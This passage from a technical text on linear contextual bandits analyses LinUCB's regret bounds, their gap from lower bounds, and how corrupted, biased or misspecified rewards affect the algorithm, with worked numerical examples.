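Regret can never exceed 2 per round, so the bound in the first row is vacuous. The second is nearly vacuous, since it would allow a learner to earn nothing on average while the best action earned 0.95 every round. Both bounds are weak because the width is large. With β = 11.1, the limit 2β√q on one round's regret is below 2 only if √q is below 0.09, and the elliptical potential lemma allows more than 22,000 rounds in which √q is at least 0.09.

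For click rates the bound is weaker still, because the rewards are small. In the example with six features and a million visits, the bound is about 130,000 clicks at δ = 0.05. If the best article has a click probability of 0.05 for every visitor, a perfect policy would get only 50,000.

Actual regret is often much lower than the bound. In the noise-free example with two actions, β = 1 is a valid width and the bound after 10,000 rounds is 1,167, but LinUCB's regret was about 3. The bound has to hold for the worst θ* and the worst sequence of available actions, and most problems are easier than that.

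The formula is useful for seeing how regret scales, but not for forecasting losses or deciding how long a trial needs to run. Going from 10 to 20 features raises the bound at ten million rounds from 1.4 to 2.5 million, so uninformative features weaken the guarantee. Separate parameters for each article raise the bound more. With twenty articles and six features each, the stacked dimension is 120 and the bound is 12.5 million, even if S stays at 1. LinUCB with separate parameters still did well at Yahoo!, so the larger bound is a reason to test the choice on data rather than rule it out.

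With probability up to δ, the ellipsoid misses θ* at some point, and the regret could then be as high as 2T. The expected regret is therefore at most the bound plus 2δT. For δ = 0.01 and ten million rounds, the extra term is 200,000. Setting δ = 1/T reduces it to 2 and increases β only slightly.

### How far the bound is from the best possible

No algorithm can guarantee regret below order d√T when the set of actions is rich enough, so LinUCB's bound is at most a factor of order log T too large. To see roughly where this limit comes from, suppose the actions are all 2ᵈ vectors with entries ±1/√d, and each entry of θ* is either √(d/T) or −√(d/T). The best action matches all the signs of θ*, and each wrong sign adds 2/√T to the regret in each round.

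Each sign changes the expected reward by only 1/√T in either direction, while the noise has size 1, so even T observations are barely enough to detect the difference. Any learner will therefore have many of the d signs wrong for much of the time, and its regret is on the order of d × T × 1/√T = d√T.

In the ten-feature example with T = 100,000, d√T is about 3,200, and the bound of 95,000 is about 30 times larger. Logarithms account for a factor of about 9 and constants for the remaining factor of about 3. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, point out that the self-normalised bound and the elliptical potential lemma each contribute a factor of √log T. They cite a 2023 result by Lattimore that the continuous-time version of the self-normalised bound cannot be improved if actions can be chosen by any adaptive rule. To remove the self-normalised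 bound's factor, a proof would have to use something specific about how LinUCB chooses actions.

### A better rate with finitely many actions

The hard example needs 2ᵈ actions. For a moderate number of actions K, Chu and colleagues proved an upper bound of order √(dT) for SupLinUCB, their modified version of LinUCB, and a lower bound of the same order, ignoring logarithmic factors. The upper bound is smaller than LinUCB's by a factor of √d. This advantage disappears when K is exponential in d, because the ignored factors include log K, which is then proportional to d.

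The extra √d in LinUCB's proof comes from the dependence between actions and noise. If past actions were independent of the noise, the noise part of the error in one action's estimated reward would be a weighted sum of independent terms with fixed weights. With probability 1 − δ, it would be at most R√(2 log(2/δ)) · √(xᵀV⁻¹x), where the multiplier on √(xᵀV⁻¹x) doesn't depend on d. Li and colleagues used this kind of width at Yahoo!. Replacing δ with δ/(KT) extends the bound to K actions over T rounds. For K = 20, T = 100,000, δ = 0.01 and R = S = λ = 1, the full width is about 7.3 in any dimension, while LinUCB's is 11.1 with ten features and 27.5 with a hundred.

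Because LinUCB's actions depend on earlier noise, the weights are not fixed, and the proof has to control the error in all d directions at once. SupLinUCB restores independence by sorting past rounds into groups by how uncertain the chosen action's reward estimate was. Whether a round enters a group depends on the action vectors and on rewards in other groups, but not on the rewards in that group.

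Valko and colleagues use a simpler version of the idea for a fixed set of actions. Their algorithm works in phases that double in length. During a phase, it always chooses the remaining action with the largest √(xᵀV⁻¹x), which it can compute without using any reward from that phase. When the phase ends, it fits a regression to that phase's data alone and drops every action that is clearly worse than another.

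The better rate does not always mean a smaller width. With 20 actions, 100,000 rounds and the other settings as before, the width in their theorem is about 26, which is smaller than LinUCB's only above roughly 90 features. Both methods also estimate from only part of the data at a time. These drawbacks help explain why people who want a working system usually choose plain LinUCB, despite its weaker guarantee. LinUCB's actual regret may well be of the smaller order too. Valko and colleagues described whether it is as an open problem in 2014.

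### When one action is clearly best

The bound improves if the best action beats every worse one by at least Δ in every round. The regret r of a round is then either zero or at least Δ, so r ≤ r²/Δ. Squaring the one-round limit 2β√q and applying the elliptical potential lemma gives

R(T) ≤ 8β² d log(1 + T/(dλ)) / Δ,

which is of order d² log²T/Δ and grows much more slowly than √T. It is the smaller of the two bounds whenever Δ exceeds the last column of the table above. At ten million rounds with Δ = 0.5, for example, it is about 380,000 instead of 1.4 million. With Δ = 0.1, it is still the larger of the two.

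Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reduce the order to (log²T + d log T + d² log log T)/Δ. They use the fact that a learner that mostly repeats one best action adds to V mainly in one direction, so the determinant of V grows less than in the worst case.

These bounds are hard to apply on a website because Δ is the smallest gap over all visitors. A single visitor who likes two articles almost equally makes Δ tiny.

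Even with a clear gap, optimism is not always the best way to explore. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Lattimore and Szepesvári that standard optimistic algorithms can be suboptimal with a finite set of actions. For example, let θ* = (1, 0) and let the actions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.99, 0.02), with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0.99. To rule out the third action, the learner must establish that the second weight in θ* is below 0.5. Playing (0, 1) measures this weight directly but adds 1 to the regret each time.

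In a long run, LinUCB stops choosing (0, 1) after about β² tries, when its score falls below 1. It keeps choosing the third action, whose score is still about 1.01. Each of these choices adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to V in the second direction, so LinUCB needs about 7,500β² of them before it stops. It loses 0.01 each time, for a total loss of 75β². Choosing (0, 1) another 3β² times would have given the same information for a loss of 3β². LinUCB never does this, because it chooses actions only by how good they might be, not by how much the learner would find out from them. Later algorithms plan their exploration to take this information into account.

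The 2017 result is consistent with the d√T log T bound because it concerns one fixed problem as T grows, whereas the bound covers the worst case for a given T.

### Widths too small to contain θ*

The proof needs a width of 11 in the ten-feature example, but operators often get better results with a smaller one. Ben Yahmed and colleagues asked whether any guarantee survives. They replaced β by an arbitrary fixed width α > 0 and proved that regret remains sublinear if the set of actions is the same in every round and has a smoothly curved boundary, like a ball or an ellipsoid. Up to very slowly growing factors, the bound is of order

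(M/m) · ((α² + β²)/α) · √(dT),

where M/m describes how uneven the curvature is and equals 1 for balls and ellipsoids. The valid width β appears in the bound, but the algorithm does not use it. At α = β, the bound becomes (M/m) d√(T log T), which improves on the usual one by a factor of √log T.

The proof replaces optimism with a different mechanism, which is easiest to see when the actions form the unit ball. The best action for a parameter θ is then the unit vector pointing in the same direction. LinUCB's choice points towards the longest vector in its ellipsoid. Let ℓ be the smallest eigenvalue of V, which measures how much the learner knows about the least explored direction. The ellipsoid extends α/√ℓ from its centre both ways along that direction, so its longest vector has a squared length of at least ‖θ̂‖² + α²/ℓ. Going from the estimate to this vector can add at most α√(xᵀV⁻¹x) to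 the length. Comparing the two shows that, after an initial period,

√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≥ α/(3‖θ*‖ℓ).

As long as some direction is poorly explored, the chosen action's estimated reward must also be uncertain. This uncertainty cannot come from the direction of the best action, because LinUCB has explored that direction in almost every round. The chosen action must therefore lean towards less explored directions, and playing it adds information about them.

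The proof turns this into a growth rate using a modified potential that stops counting a direction once LinUCB has explored it well. This potential is bounded and every round adds to it, so ℓ must double within a number of rounds proportional to dℓ²/α². Over t rounds, ℓ therefore grows at least in proportion to α√(t/d).

Güçlü, Bose and Birge (2026), in *A Unified Optimism-Agnostic Framework for Linear Bandits over Spherical Action Sets*, describe a similar effect for variants of LinUCB and of Thompson sampling, which explores by drawing a random parameter each round. These algorithms explore more when they have accumulated less information. If a measure of information Λ grows by at least a constant divided by Λ in each round, then Λ² grows at least linearly, so Λ grows at least as fast as √t.

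Curvature also means that small errors add little regret, because on the unit sphere the regret of an action equals ‖θ*‖/2 times its squared distance from the best action. When ℓ is of order √t, the estimation error is of order t^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms, so the regret of round t is of order t^(−1/2) and the total over T rounds is of order √T. The argument saves one factor of √log T by not using the elliptical potential lemma.

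In simulations on a ten-dimensional unit ball, Ben Yahmed and colleagues compared widths from β/256 to 2β, with β = 20, running each width 48 times for 16,300 rounds. Regret grew like √t for every width. It was lowest at β/4, about 40% below the regret at β, although the confidence ellipsoid did not contain θ* in about three quarters of the rounds at β/4 and almost never contained it at β/16 and below. The regret bound is twice as large at β/4 as at β, so it is a poor guide to the best width.

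The result fails when the action set has corners. The paper's counterexample uses a diamond of actions with corners at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), and θ* = (0.25, 1). The best action is (0, 0.5), which earns 0.5, while (1, 0) earns 0.25. Suppose λ = 1 and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1/8. Then, for any confidence width up to 3/16, the algorithm never chooses the best action in more than 49% of runs, and its regret in those runs is at least 0.25 per round.

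LinUCB starts with one of the two long vectors because they have the largest bonus. It soon estimates a reward of about 0.25 for (1, 0), while (0, 0.5) still has an estimate of zero and a bonus of at most 0.5 × 3/16 = 0.094. LinUCB therefore never tries (0, 0.5), and its estimate and bonus don't change. At a corner of the action set, the same action stays best for a whole range of parameters, whereas on a curved set a slightly different parameter would have led to a slightly different action and some new information. The standard width for this problem is about 1.7 at T = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, which gives (0, 0.5) a bonus of about 0.86, enough for LinUCB to try it.

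A list of articles consists of separate points, so, as with the diamond, the new theorem does not justify a small β on a news site. Tuning β on recorded data may still work, but the counterexample suggests checking several runs, because a single run has about an even chance of looking fine.

The theorem also does not cover corrupted rewards, because it assumes zero-mean noise and its proof still requires the estimate to stay within the valid width β of θ*. With clean rewards and a small α, the ellipsoid misses θ* because it is too small, but its centre still converges to θ*. Corruption moves the centre away from θ*, and more exploration does not correct this if the new rewards are also corrupted.

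## Measuring corruption and what a fixed total of it does to LinUCB

Corrupted rewards move the centre of LinUCB's ellipsoid away from θ* by an amount that depends on the size of the changes and on which rewards they affect. Researchers add up the changes in several ways, so the same corruption can be small by one measure and large by another.

### Adding up the changes

The corruption total C is the sum of |cₜ| over all rounds. A simpler measure is the number of corrupted rounds. When rewards are clicks, the two are equal, because adding or removing a click changes the reward by 1.

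Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also use a quadratic measure,

C_r = √( T Σ cₜ² ),

which gives large changes more weight than small ones. It is never smaller than C, and it is at most √(CT) if no single change exceeds 1. They apply it to the largest change that the adversary makes to any action's reward in each round, while other papers apply it to the chosen action only, as here.

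The last measure also covers rewards that the learner never sees. Suppose the adversary decides in each round how it would change the reward of every available action x, and call that change cₜ(x). Then

C′ = Σₜ maxₓ |cₜ(x)|

adds up the largest planned change in each round, so C′ is at least C.

The table compares three cases over 10,000 rounds. In the first, a fault adds 1 to the reward in 100 rounds, whatever the action. In the second, a badly calibrated sensor adds 0.01 in every round. In the third, someone gives article B a false click each time the learner shows it, which happens 100 times.

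| Case | Corrupted rounds | C | C_r | C′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 added in 100 rounds | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 added in every round | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| False clicks on B | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

C is the same in all three cases, but the other measures differ by factors of up to 100. Depending on the algorithm, corruption adds a term of order dC, √d·C_r or √d·C′ to the regret bound. With ten features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the dC term is 1,000 in every case. The √d·C_r term is about 320 for the sensor and 3,200 for the other two. The √d·C′ term is about 320 for the fault and the sensor, but 32,000 for the false clicks, which is more than the largest possible regret of 20,000. So none of these bounds is always the best.

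A single extreme reading can dominate any of the sums. If a broken sensor reports a reward of one million, C is about one million. Wei and colleagues point out that a learner who knows the plausible range of rewards can replace any reading outside that range with the nearest endpoint. In the setting of *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, accurate readings lie between −2 and 2, so this limits the effective change in any round to 4.

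### Seeing the action first

A strong adversary sees the learner's action before altering the reward, while a weak one has to commit beforehand. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) assumes a strong adversary and measures corruption by C. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) assumes a weak one and uses C′, rescaled by the range of the noise. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) also assumes a weak adversary, which may know the learner's policy and all past rounds but not the current action.

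*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that guarantees against strong and weak adversaries are equivalent to guarantees in terms of C and C′, respectively. This is because a strong adversary loses nothing by choosing a corruption for each action in advance, then applying the one for the action the learner picks.

A strong adversary can make its corruption budget C last longer than a weak one can. Suppose there are d actions with separate parameters, and one action earns 1 while the others earn 0. Whenever the learner picks the good action, the adversary reports 0, which uses 1 unit of its budget. The learner sees only zeros until it has picked the good action C times, so it cannot tell which action is good. On average it makes at least (d − 1)C/2 bad choices before then, or 450 with ten actions and C = 100. This is the idea behind a known lower bound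 of order dC on the regret of any algorithm. Against a learner that picks at random, a weak adversary would have to use 1 unit in every round, and the same budget would run out after 100 rounds.

LinUCB is deterministic, so anyone who knows the available actions, the past rewards and the tie-breaking rule can compute its next choice. A weak adversary can then plan a change for that action alone, which makes C′ equal to C, so assuming a weak adversary gives LinUCB no extra protection. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order d√T + dC′, while their randomised algorithm achieves d√T + √d·C′ when the set of actions is fixed.

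### How corruption enters the estimate

The error of the ridge estimate had two parts when rewards were clean, one from noise and one from the penalty. Corruption adds a third. With z for the sum of the chosen action vectors, each multiplied by its noise, and u for the same sum with corruption in place of noise,

θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹z + V⁻¹u − λV⁻¹θ*.

Measured in the way that defines the ellipsoid, the error is at most

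√(zᵀV⁻¹z) + √(uᵀV⁻¹u) + √λ S.

The earlier bound on the noise term still holds even though corruption influences LinUCB's choices, because it allows any rule for choosing actions.

Unlike noise, corruption need not average zero, so its term needs a different argument. The simplest one, which He and colleagues trace to earlier papers, bounds each round separately:

√(uᵀV⁻¹u) ≤ Σ |cₛ| √(xₛᵀV⁻¹xₛ) ≤ C/√λ.

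The second step holds because V is at least λI and the vectors have length at most 1. With λ ≥ 1, the corruption term is at most C. A width of β + C therefore keeps θ* inside the ellipsoid with the same probability as before. This increases the width from β, which is of order √d, to order √d + C.

If the operator knows only C, a much smaller increase is not safe, because the whole total might fall on one reward. If that reward is for an action of length 1 that LinUCB has chosen once and that is orthogonal to the other actions it has chosen, the corruption term is C/√2 when λ = 1.

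A smaller increase is enough if every change is small. Imagine running ridge regression with the corruptions cₛ as the rewards. The smallest value of its objective is Σcₛ² − uᵀV⁻¹u, and this can't be negative because the objective is a sum of squares. Hence

√(uᵀV⁻¹u) ≤ √(Σ cₛ²).

If no change exceeds 1, the right-hand side is at most √C. For a hundred false clicks, the width then has to increase by 10 instead of 100.

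### The regret bound with a wider ellipsoid

Once θ* is back inside the ellipsoid, the rest of the regret proof applies without changes. Putting the new width into it gives

R(T) ≤ 2(β + C) √( 2dT log(1 + T/(dλ)) ).

Ignoring logarithms, this is of order d√T + C√(dT). With the smaller increase, it is of order d√T + √d·C_r, a rate that Liu and colleagues credit to Foster and colleagues and to Takemura and colleagues.

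The next table shows both bounds for ten features, ten million rounds and the settings used for the clean bound (R = S = λ = 1 and δ = 0.01). The last column assumes that no change exceeds 1.

| C | Bound with width β + C | Bound with width β + √C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 2.4 million | 1.7 million |
| 100 | 11.9 million | 2.4 million |
| 1,000 | vacuous | 4.7 million |

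With a width of β + C, thirteen false clicks in ten million rounds are enough to double the regret bound, and about 180 raise it above 20 million, the largest regret possible. With the smaller increase in width, it takes about 31,000 false clicks for the bound to exceed 20 million.

Two of the first papers on corrupted linear contextual bandits state a larger corruption term, of order dC√T. Ding and colleagues increase the width by C times √(Σ xₛᵀV⁻¹xₛ), where each term uses the V from before round s. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the square root by order √(d log T), or 16.6 in the example. The bound on u above shows that this factor is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues add C√d because their algorithm gives more weight to rewards with low noise, and a corrupted reward can receive this extra weight too. The weighting makes their regret bound smaller when the noise has low variance.

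If the operator keeps the old width β, the proof gives nothing useful. Let x be the chosen action and x° the best one. Repeating the three steps of the optimism argument with an error of up to β + C gives

x°·θ* − x·θ* ≤ (2β + C)√(xᵀV⁻¹x) + C√(x°ᵀV⁻¹x°).

The first term shrinks as LinUCB keeps choosing x. The second depends on how well LinUCB has explored the best action, and may never shrink if LinUCB has stopped choosing that action. The elliptical potential lemma covers only chosen actions, so the bound on total regret can grow linearly with T in this case. In *Stochastic Linear Optimization with Adversarial Corruption*, Li, Lou and Shan (2019) note that OFUL's regret itself can be linear even when the corruption seems small.

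### One false reward

The earlier example with two actions shows how this happens. The actions are A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8), with true rewards of 0.5 and 0.78, no noise, and λ = β = 1. LinUCB again chooses A in round 1 and B in round 2, but this time it observes a corrupted reward of −0.78 for B instead of 0.78, so C = 1.56.

The design matrix is the same as in the clean run, so both bonuses are still 0.671. The vector b changes from (0.968, 0.624) to (0.032, −0.624), and the estimate becomes θ̂ = (0.097, −0.409). A's score is now 0.097 + 0.671 = 0.768, and B's is −0.269 + 0.671 = 0.402. The one false reward makes LinUCB choose A instead of B, which led by 1.105 to 1.025 in the clean run.

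Suppose every later reward is accurate. LinUCB keeps choosing A, whose score falls towards 0.5 as its bonus shrinks. Choosing A reveals only the first weight in θ*, so B's estimate settles near −0.121 and its bonus near 0.625, for a score of about 0.503. A's score takes about 95,000 rounds to fall below B's. LinUCB then tries B, receives a reward of 0.78, and stays with it.

If the false report had been −0.79, B's score would have settled just below 0.5 and LinUCB would never have tried B again. Its regret would have grown by 0.28 every round after that, even though the corruption totaled only 1.57. Clipping would not have helped, because −0.79 is a plausible reward when expected rewards can range from −1 to 1.

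A wider ellipsoid prevents this. With a width of β + C = 2.56, LinUCB still chooses A in rounds 3, 4 and 5, but in round 6 B's score is 1.467 and A's is 1.449. The table shows the results after 100,000 rounds.

| Run | Choices of A | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rewards, width 1 | 11 | 3.1 |
| One reward reported as −0.78, width 1 | about 95,000 | about 26,700 |
| One reward reported as −0.78, width 2.56 | about 80 | about 22 |

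Widening the ellipsoid adds exploration, which raises regret by about 19 compared with the clean run. The increase is roughly the same even if nobody corrupts the rewards.

### Where corruption does most damage

Changing one past reward, for action xₛ, by an amount c changes the estimated reward of any action x by exactly

c · xᵀV⁻¹xₛ.

In the example, BᵀV⁻¹B was 0.45 after round 2, so a change of −1.56 lowered B's estimate by 0.70. If LinUCB had already chosen B 100 times, the same change would have lowered it by less than 0.016, and B would have stayed well ahead. A false reward therefore has the most influence when LinUCB has little other data in the same direction of feature space, which is true of every direction in the first rounds and later of the actions LinUCB rarely chooses.

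Later data does not always dilute early corruption, because LinUCB collects new data only about the actions it chooses. If a false reward makes a bad action look good, LinUCB chooses it more often, and accurate rewards soon correct the estimate. But the error stays if it makes the best action look bad enough that LinUCB stops choosing it. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* describes an example from click fraud, in which a bot keeps making searches that trigger a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it.

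Randomised algorithms have a similar weakness. Many of them divide each observed reward by the probability with which they chose the action, which keeps the estimates unbiased when rewards are uncorrupted. If an action has a probability of 0.01, a change of 1 in its reward moves its estimate by 100. A strong adversary can save its budget for rounds in which the algorithm chooses an unlikely action.

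Widening the ellipsoid does not always undo early damage. Wei and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example where θ* = 1. Suppose the actions in the first 100 rounds are 1 and −1, and someone reverses the sign of every reward, so the total corruption is 200. After that, the actions are 0.01 and −0.01 and all rewards are accurate. The two actions always have equal bonuses, so LinUCB chooses by the sign of its estimate, however wide the ellipsoid is.

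Each false round adds −1 to b, and each accurate round adds 0.01² = 0.0001. The learner needs a million accurate rounds to outweigh the first hundred. Until then, it picks the wrong action and loses 0.02 per round, or about 20,000 in total. An additive bound of order √T + C would be around 1,200 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Wei and colleagues choose the size of the later actions based on C and T, and obtain regret of order √(CT) for any width. The upper bound with the smaller increase has the same order when d = 1 and no reward is changed by more than a constant, so a better choice of width cannot improve it much. Doing better requires changing the estimate itself, which He and colleagues do by giving less weight to rewards from poorly explored directions.

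### Why an additive cost became the goal

In 2018, *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* pointed out that standard algorithms for bandits without features base most of their decisions on a short initial period of exploration. Corrupting on the order of log T early rounds can be enough to make an algorithm permanently discard its best action.

The paper's first remedy is to widen the confidence intervals. Without features, an action's estimate is the average of its n observed rewards, so corruption can move it by at most C/n, and the paper widens the interval by that amount. When each action has its own parameter, a LinUCB width of β + C adds about C/√n instead. Summed over the rounds in which a learner chooses the action, the added width is of order C log T without features and as much as order C√T in LinUCB, so widening can increase the regret bound more in LinUCB.

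No learner can avoid some regret in proportion to C. Suppose one of two actions earns 1 more per round than the other, and an adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so its regret over them is C/2 on average.

The 2018 paper's main algorithm does not require C as an input, but its guarantee multiplies the usual regret by a factor of order KC, where K is the number of actions. A year later, *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* replaced that factor with an added term of order KC. The paper compares the two bounds on a standard hard problem, in which the best action is better than the others by only √(K/T). With ten actions and a million rounds, the clean regret is about 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. At C = 32, the multiplicative bound reaches a million, the largest regret possible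 over that many rounds. The added term is 320 and would equal the clean regret only if C were about 320.

If corruption only adds a term to the regret bound, an algorithm can tolerate a certain amount of it with almost no increase in the bound. Additive bounds became the standard for linear rewards too. In 2019, Li, Lou and Shan came close to one for a fixed set of actions, with a corruption term proportional to C but divided by the gap between the best and second-best actions. For action sets that change from round to round, Zhao and colleagues and Ding and colleagues still had multiplicative bounds. In 2022, He and colleagues proved a regret bound of d√T + dC for known C. This matches the lower bounds up to logarithms, and it keeps regret at the uncorrupted order of d√T as long as C is at most of order √T.

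## When rewards are biased in every round

A badly calibrated sensor or a consistently lenient reviewer changes every reward a little, so the corruption total C grows in proportion to T. With a bias of 0.01 per round, C passes √T after 10,000 rounds, and bounds of order d√T + dC no longer promise sublinear regret. How much harm the bias does depends on how it varies from one action to another. Write bias(x) for the average amount by which the observed reward of action x exceeds its true reward:

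expected observed reward = x·θ* + bias(x)

If the bias is the same for every action, LinUCB can usually still learn which action is best. If the bias is a linear function of the features, LinUCB may settle on the wrong action, and the bias can't be detected from the observed rewards. If no linear function matches the bias, the error in LinUCB's estimates can be √d times as large as the bias.

### The same amount added to every reward

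If every observed reward is 0.2 too high, the ranking of the actions stays the same. LinUCB can handle this bias as long as some parameter vector reproduces the extra 0.2. If the model has a constant feature equal to 1, adding 0.2 to that feature's weight is enough, so the constant feature in the Yahoo! models also protects against this kind of bias.

More generally, the features can express a constant if some vector v satisfies x·v = 1 for every action's feature vector x. In the running example with A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and θ* = (0.5, 0.6), v = (1, 0.5) satisfies this condition. Adding 0.2 to both rewards moves the learned parameter to (0.7, 0.7), and B still leads A by 0.28. The learned parameter is longer than θ*, so the operator may need a larger value of S, the assumed limit on the parameter's length.

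Without such a vector, even a constant bias can reverse the ranking of the actions. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) shows that OFUL can lose a fixed amount per round, using two actions with a single feature, equal to 1 for the first action and 2 for the second. Let θ* = 0.1, so that the true rewards are 0.1 and 0.2, and suppose a faulty instrument reads 0.5 too low. The observed rewards are then −0.4 and −0.3. A line through the origin fits the first with a slope of −0.4 and the second with a slope of −0.15, and least squares on any mixture of the two gives a slope in between. The slope is therefore always negative, which makes the action with the smaller feature look better. LinUCB chooses that action in almost every round and loses 0.1 each time.

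### A bias that is linear in the features

Now suppose bias(x) = x·b for some vector b. The observed reward is then x·(θ* + b) plus noise. This is the ordinary linear reward model with a different parameter, so LinUCB learns θ* + b. With b = (0.4, −0.4), the learned parameter in the running example is (0.9, 0.2).

| Action | True reward | Bias | Expected observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.50 | +0.40 | 0.90 |
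| B = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.78 | −0.08 | 0.70 |

LinUCB settles on A, which appears better than B by 0.20 but is actually worse by 0.28. The vector (0.9, 0.2) has norm below 1, so it satisfies every assumption of the regret proof, and regret computed from the observed rewards is sublinear. Over 100,000 rounds without noise and with λ = β = 1, the gap-dependent bound limits this observed regret to 866. LinUCB can therefore choose B at most about 4,330 times, so its true regret is at least 26,700. Choosing A in every round would give a true regret of 28,000.

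Widening the ellipsoid does not help, because β would have to grow in proportion to √T to keep θ* inside, and the exploration bonuses would then never shrink to zero. However, if the bias of every action lies between −ε and ε, an action that looks best on the observed rewards is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one.

In some problems, every bias is of this kind. If the vectors of the available actions are linearly independent and stay the same, then for any set of biases there is a b that reproduces it exactly. The earlier example of bots clicking on article B is one such problem, because each article has its own parameter and a single constant feature.

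### No algorithm can detect a linear bias from the rewards alone

The proof compares two worlds with the same actions and noise. In the unbiased world, the true parameter is (0.9, 0.2). In the biased world, the true parameter is (0.5, 0.6) and the bias vector is (0.4, −0.4). In both worlds, the observed reward is 0.90 plus noise for A and 0.70 plus noise for B.

For any algorithm, even a randomized one, the history of the whole run has the same distribution in both worlds, by induction on the number of rounds. In round 1 the algorithm has no data, so it chooses A with the same probability in both worlds, and the reward it then observes has the same distribution. If the history of the first t rounds has the same distribution in both worlds, so does the history of t + 1 rounds, because the algorithm picks its next action from that history and the distribution of the next observed reward depends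 only on the action. Any statistical test on the history therefore raises an alarm equally often in the two worlds.

The argument also gives a lower bound on regret. Let n be the expected number of rounds in which the algorithm chooses A, which is the same in both worlds. Its expected regret is 0.20(T − n) in the honest world and 0.28n in the biased one. If its regret is sublinear in the honest world, n/T approaches 1 and its regret in the biased world is about 0.28 per round. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when the algorithm chooses A in about 42% of rounds, which gives a regret of about 0.117 per round in either world.

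The proof covers only what can be learned from the observed rewards, so outside information, such as an audit of some rounds with trusted rewards, could still help. It also means that someone who wants to promote an action can choose b to do so without leaving evidence in the rewards.

### A bias that no linear model fits

Most biases are partly linear, and the linear part shifts the learned parameter as above. The rest is misspecification, and its largest absolute value over all actions is the misspecification level ε. To study misspecification separately, we assume that the linear part is zero.

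Much of the research on this problem treats the deviation as part of the true reward, so the true rewards are slightly nonlinear and the observed rewards are accurate apart from noise. Regret measured with these true rewards differs from regret measured with x·θ* by at most 2εT, so an upper bound of order ε√d·T on one also holds for the other.

The bound follows from a result in the previous section. Changes cₛ to the observed rewards add at most √(Σ cₛ²) to the error of the ridge estimate, measured in the way that defines the ellipsoid. If no change exceeds ε, this is at most ε√T. A width of β + ε√T therefore keeps θ* inside the ellipsoid, and the rest of the regret proof gives

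R(T) ≤ 2(β + ε√T) √( 2dT log(1 + T/(dλ)) ).

The bias adds 2εT√(2d log(1 + T/(dλ))) to the regret bound, which is of order ε√d·T up to a factor of √log T. The general bound for a known corruption total C is d√T + dC. With C = εT, its corruption term is dεT, which is larger by a factor of √d.

The remaining √d appears because small biases can add up. Suppose a learner has tried only the d actions that each have one feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and the observed reward of each is ε too low. The fitted weights are then all ε too low. For an action with all d features equal to 1/√d, the estimated reward is too low by d × ε/√d = ε√d. With 100 features and a bias of 0.01, the error is 0.1.

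Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) proved in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* that no algorithm can avoid this factor, apart from logarithms, when there are about as many actions as rounds. Their proof uses a large set of almost perpendicular vectors. With 1,000 features, for example, there are 100,000 action vectors of length 1 whose pairwise inner products are at most about 0.3 in absolute value. Let θ* point along one of them and have length 3.3ε. That action earns 3.3ε, and all the others earn at most ε in absolute value. A bias of at most ε can then reduce the average observed reward of every other action to zero. The learner can find the best action only by trying it, which takes about 50,000 attempts on average.

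Ordinary prediction does not have this problem. Lattimore and colleagues point out that if test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error after n observations is only of order d/n + ε². A bandit learner instead looks for the action with the highest prediction, and that prediction may be far off.

### What happens without the extra width

Lattimore and colleagues also constructed an example in which unmodified LinUCB fails. It has ε = 0.01, 100 million rounds and a true parameter θ* of (0.5, −0.5). In the first half, each round offers only one action, which alternates between (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). The true rewards of these actions are 0.005 and −0.005, but biases of −0.01 and +0.01 reverse their signs. LinUCB's estimate therefore approaches (−0.5, 0.5), the opposite of θ*.

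In the second half, the available actions are (2, 1), which earns 0.5, and (0, 0), which earns 0. LinUCB estimates a reward of −0.5 for (2, 1), and the bonus is 0.42 with the standard width for δ = 1/T, so LinUCB chooses (0, 0). This choice adds nothing to V, so LinUCB repeats it for the remaining 50 million rounds and loses 0.5 in each.

To fix this, Lattimore and colleagues add a second bonus to each action's score:

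ε Σₛ |xᵀV⁻¹xₛ|

The sum over past rounds is the most that biases of up to ε could have shifted the estimate for x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is never larger than the bonus from adding ε√T to the width. In the example, it is almost 3 for (2, 1), so the modified algorithm tries that action at once. The regret bound is of order d√T log T + εT√(d log T).

The wider ellipsoid and the extra bonus both require the operator to know ε, but SupLinUCB does not. This algorithm, from Chu and colleagues, sorts past rounds by how uncertain each choice was. Vial, Parulekar and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes*, credit Takemura and colleagues with a proof that a version of SupLinUCB achieves a similar bound without knowing ε, and explain why it works. If ε were known, a learner could explore until its uncertainty fell to about ε and then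 exploit, because more data would not remove the bias. SupLinUCB in effect runs this strategy for thresholds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. At each threshold it discards only the actions that are clearly worse at that level of precision, so a threshold that is too high or too low adds little regret.

### When the bias term takes over

The clean regret is of order d√T and the bias term of order ε√d·T. They are equal when ε = √(d/T). With ten features, ignoring constants and logarithms, the comparison looks like this:

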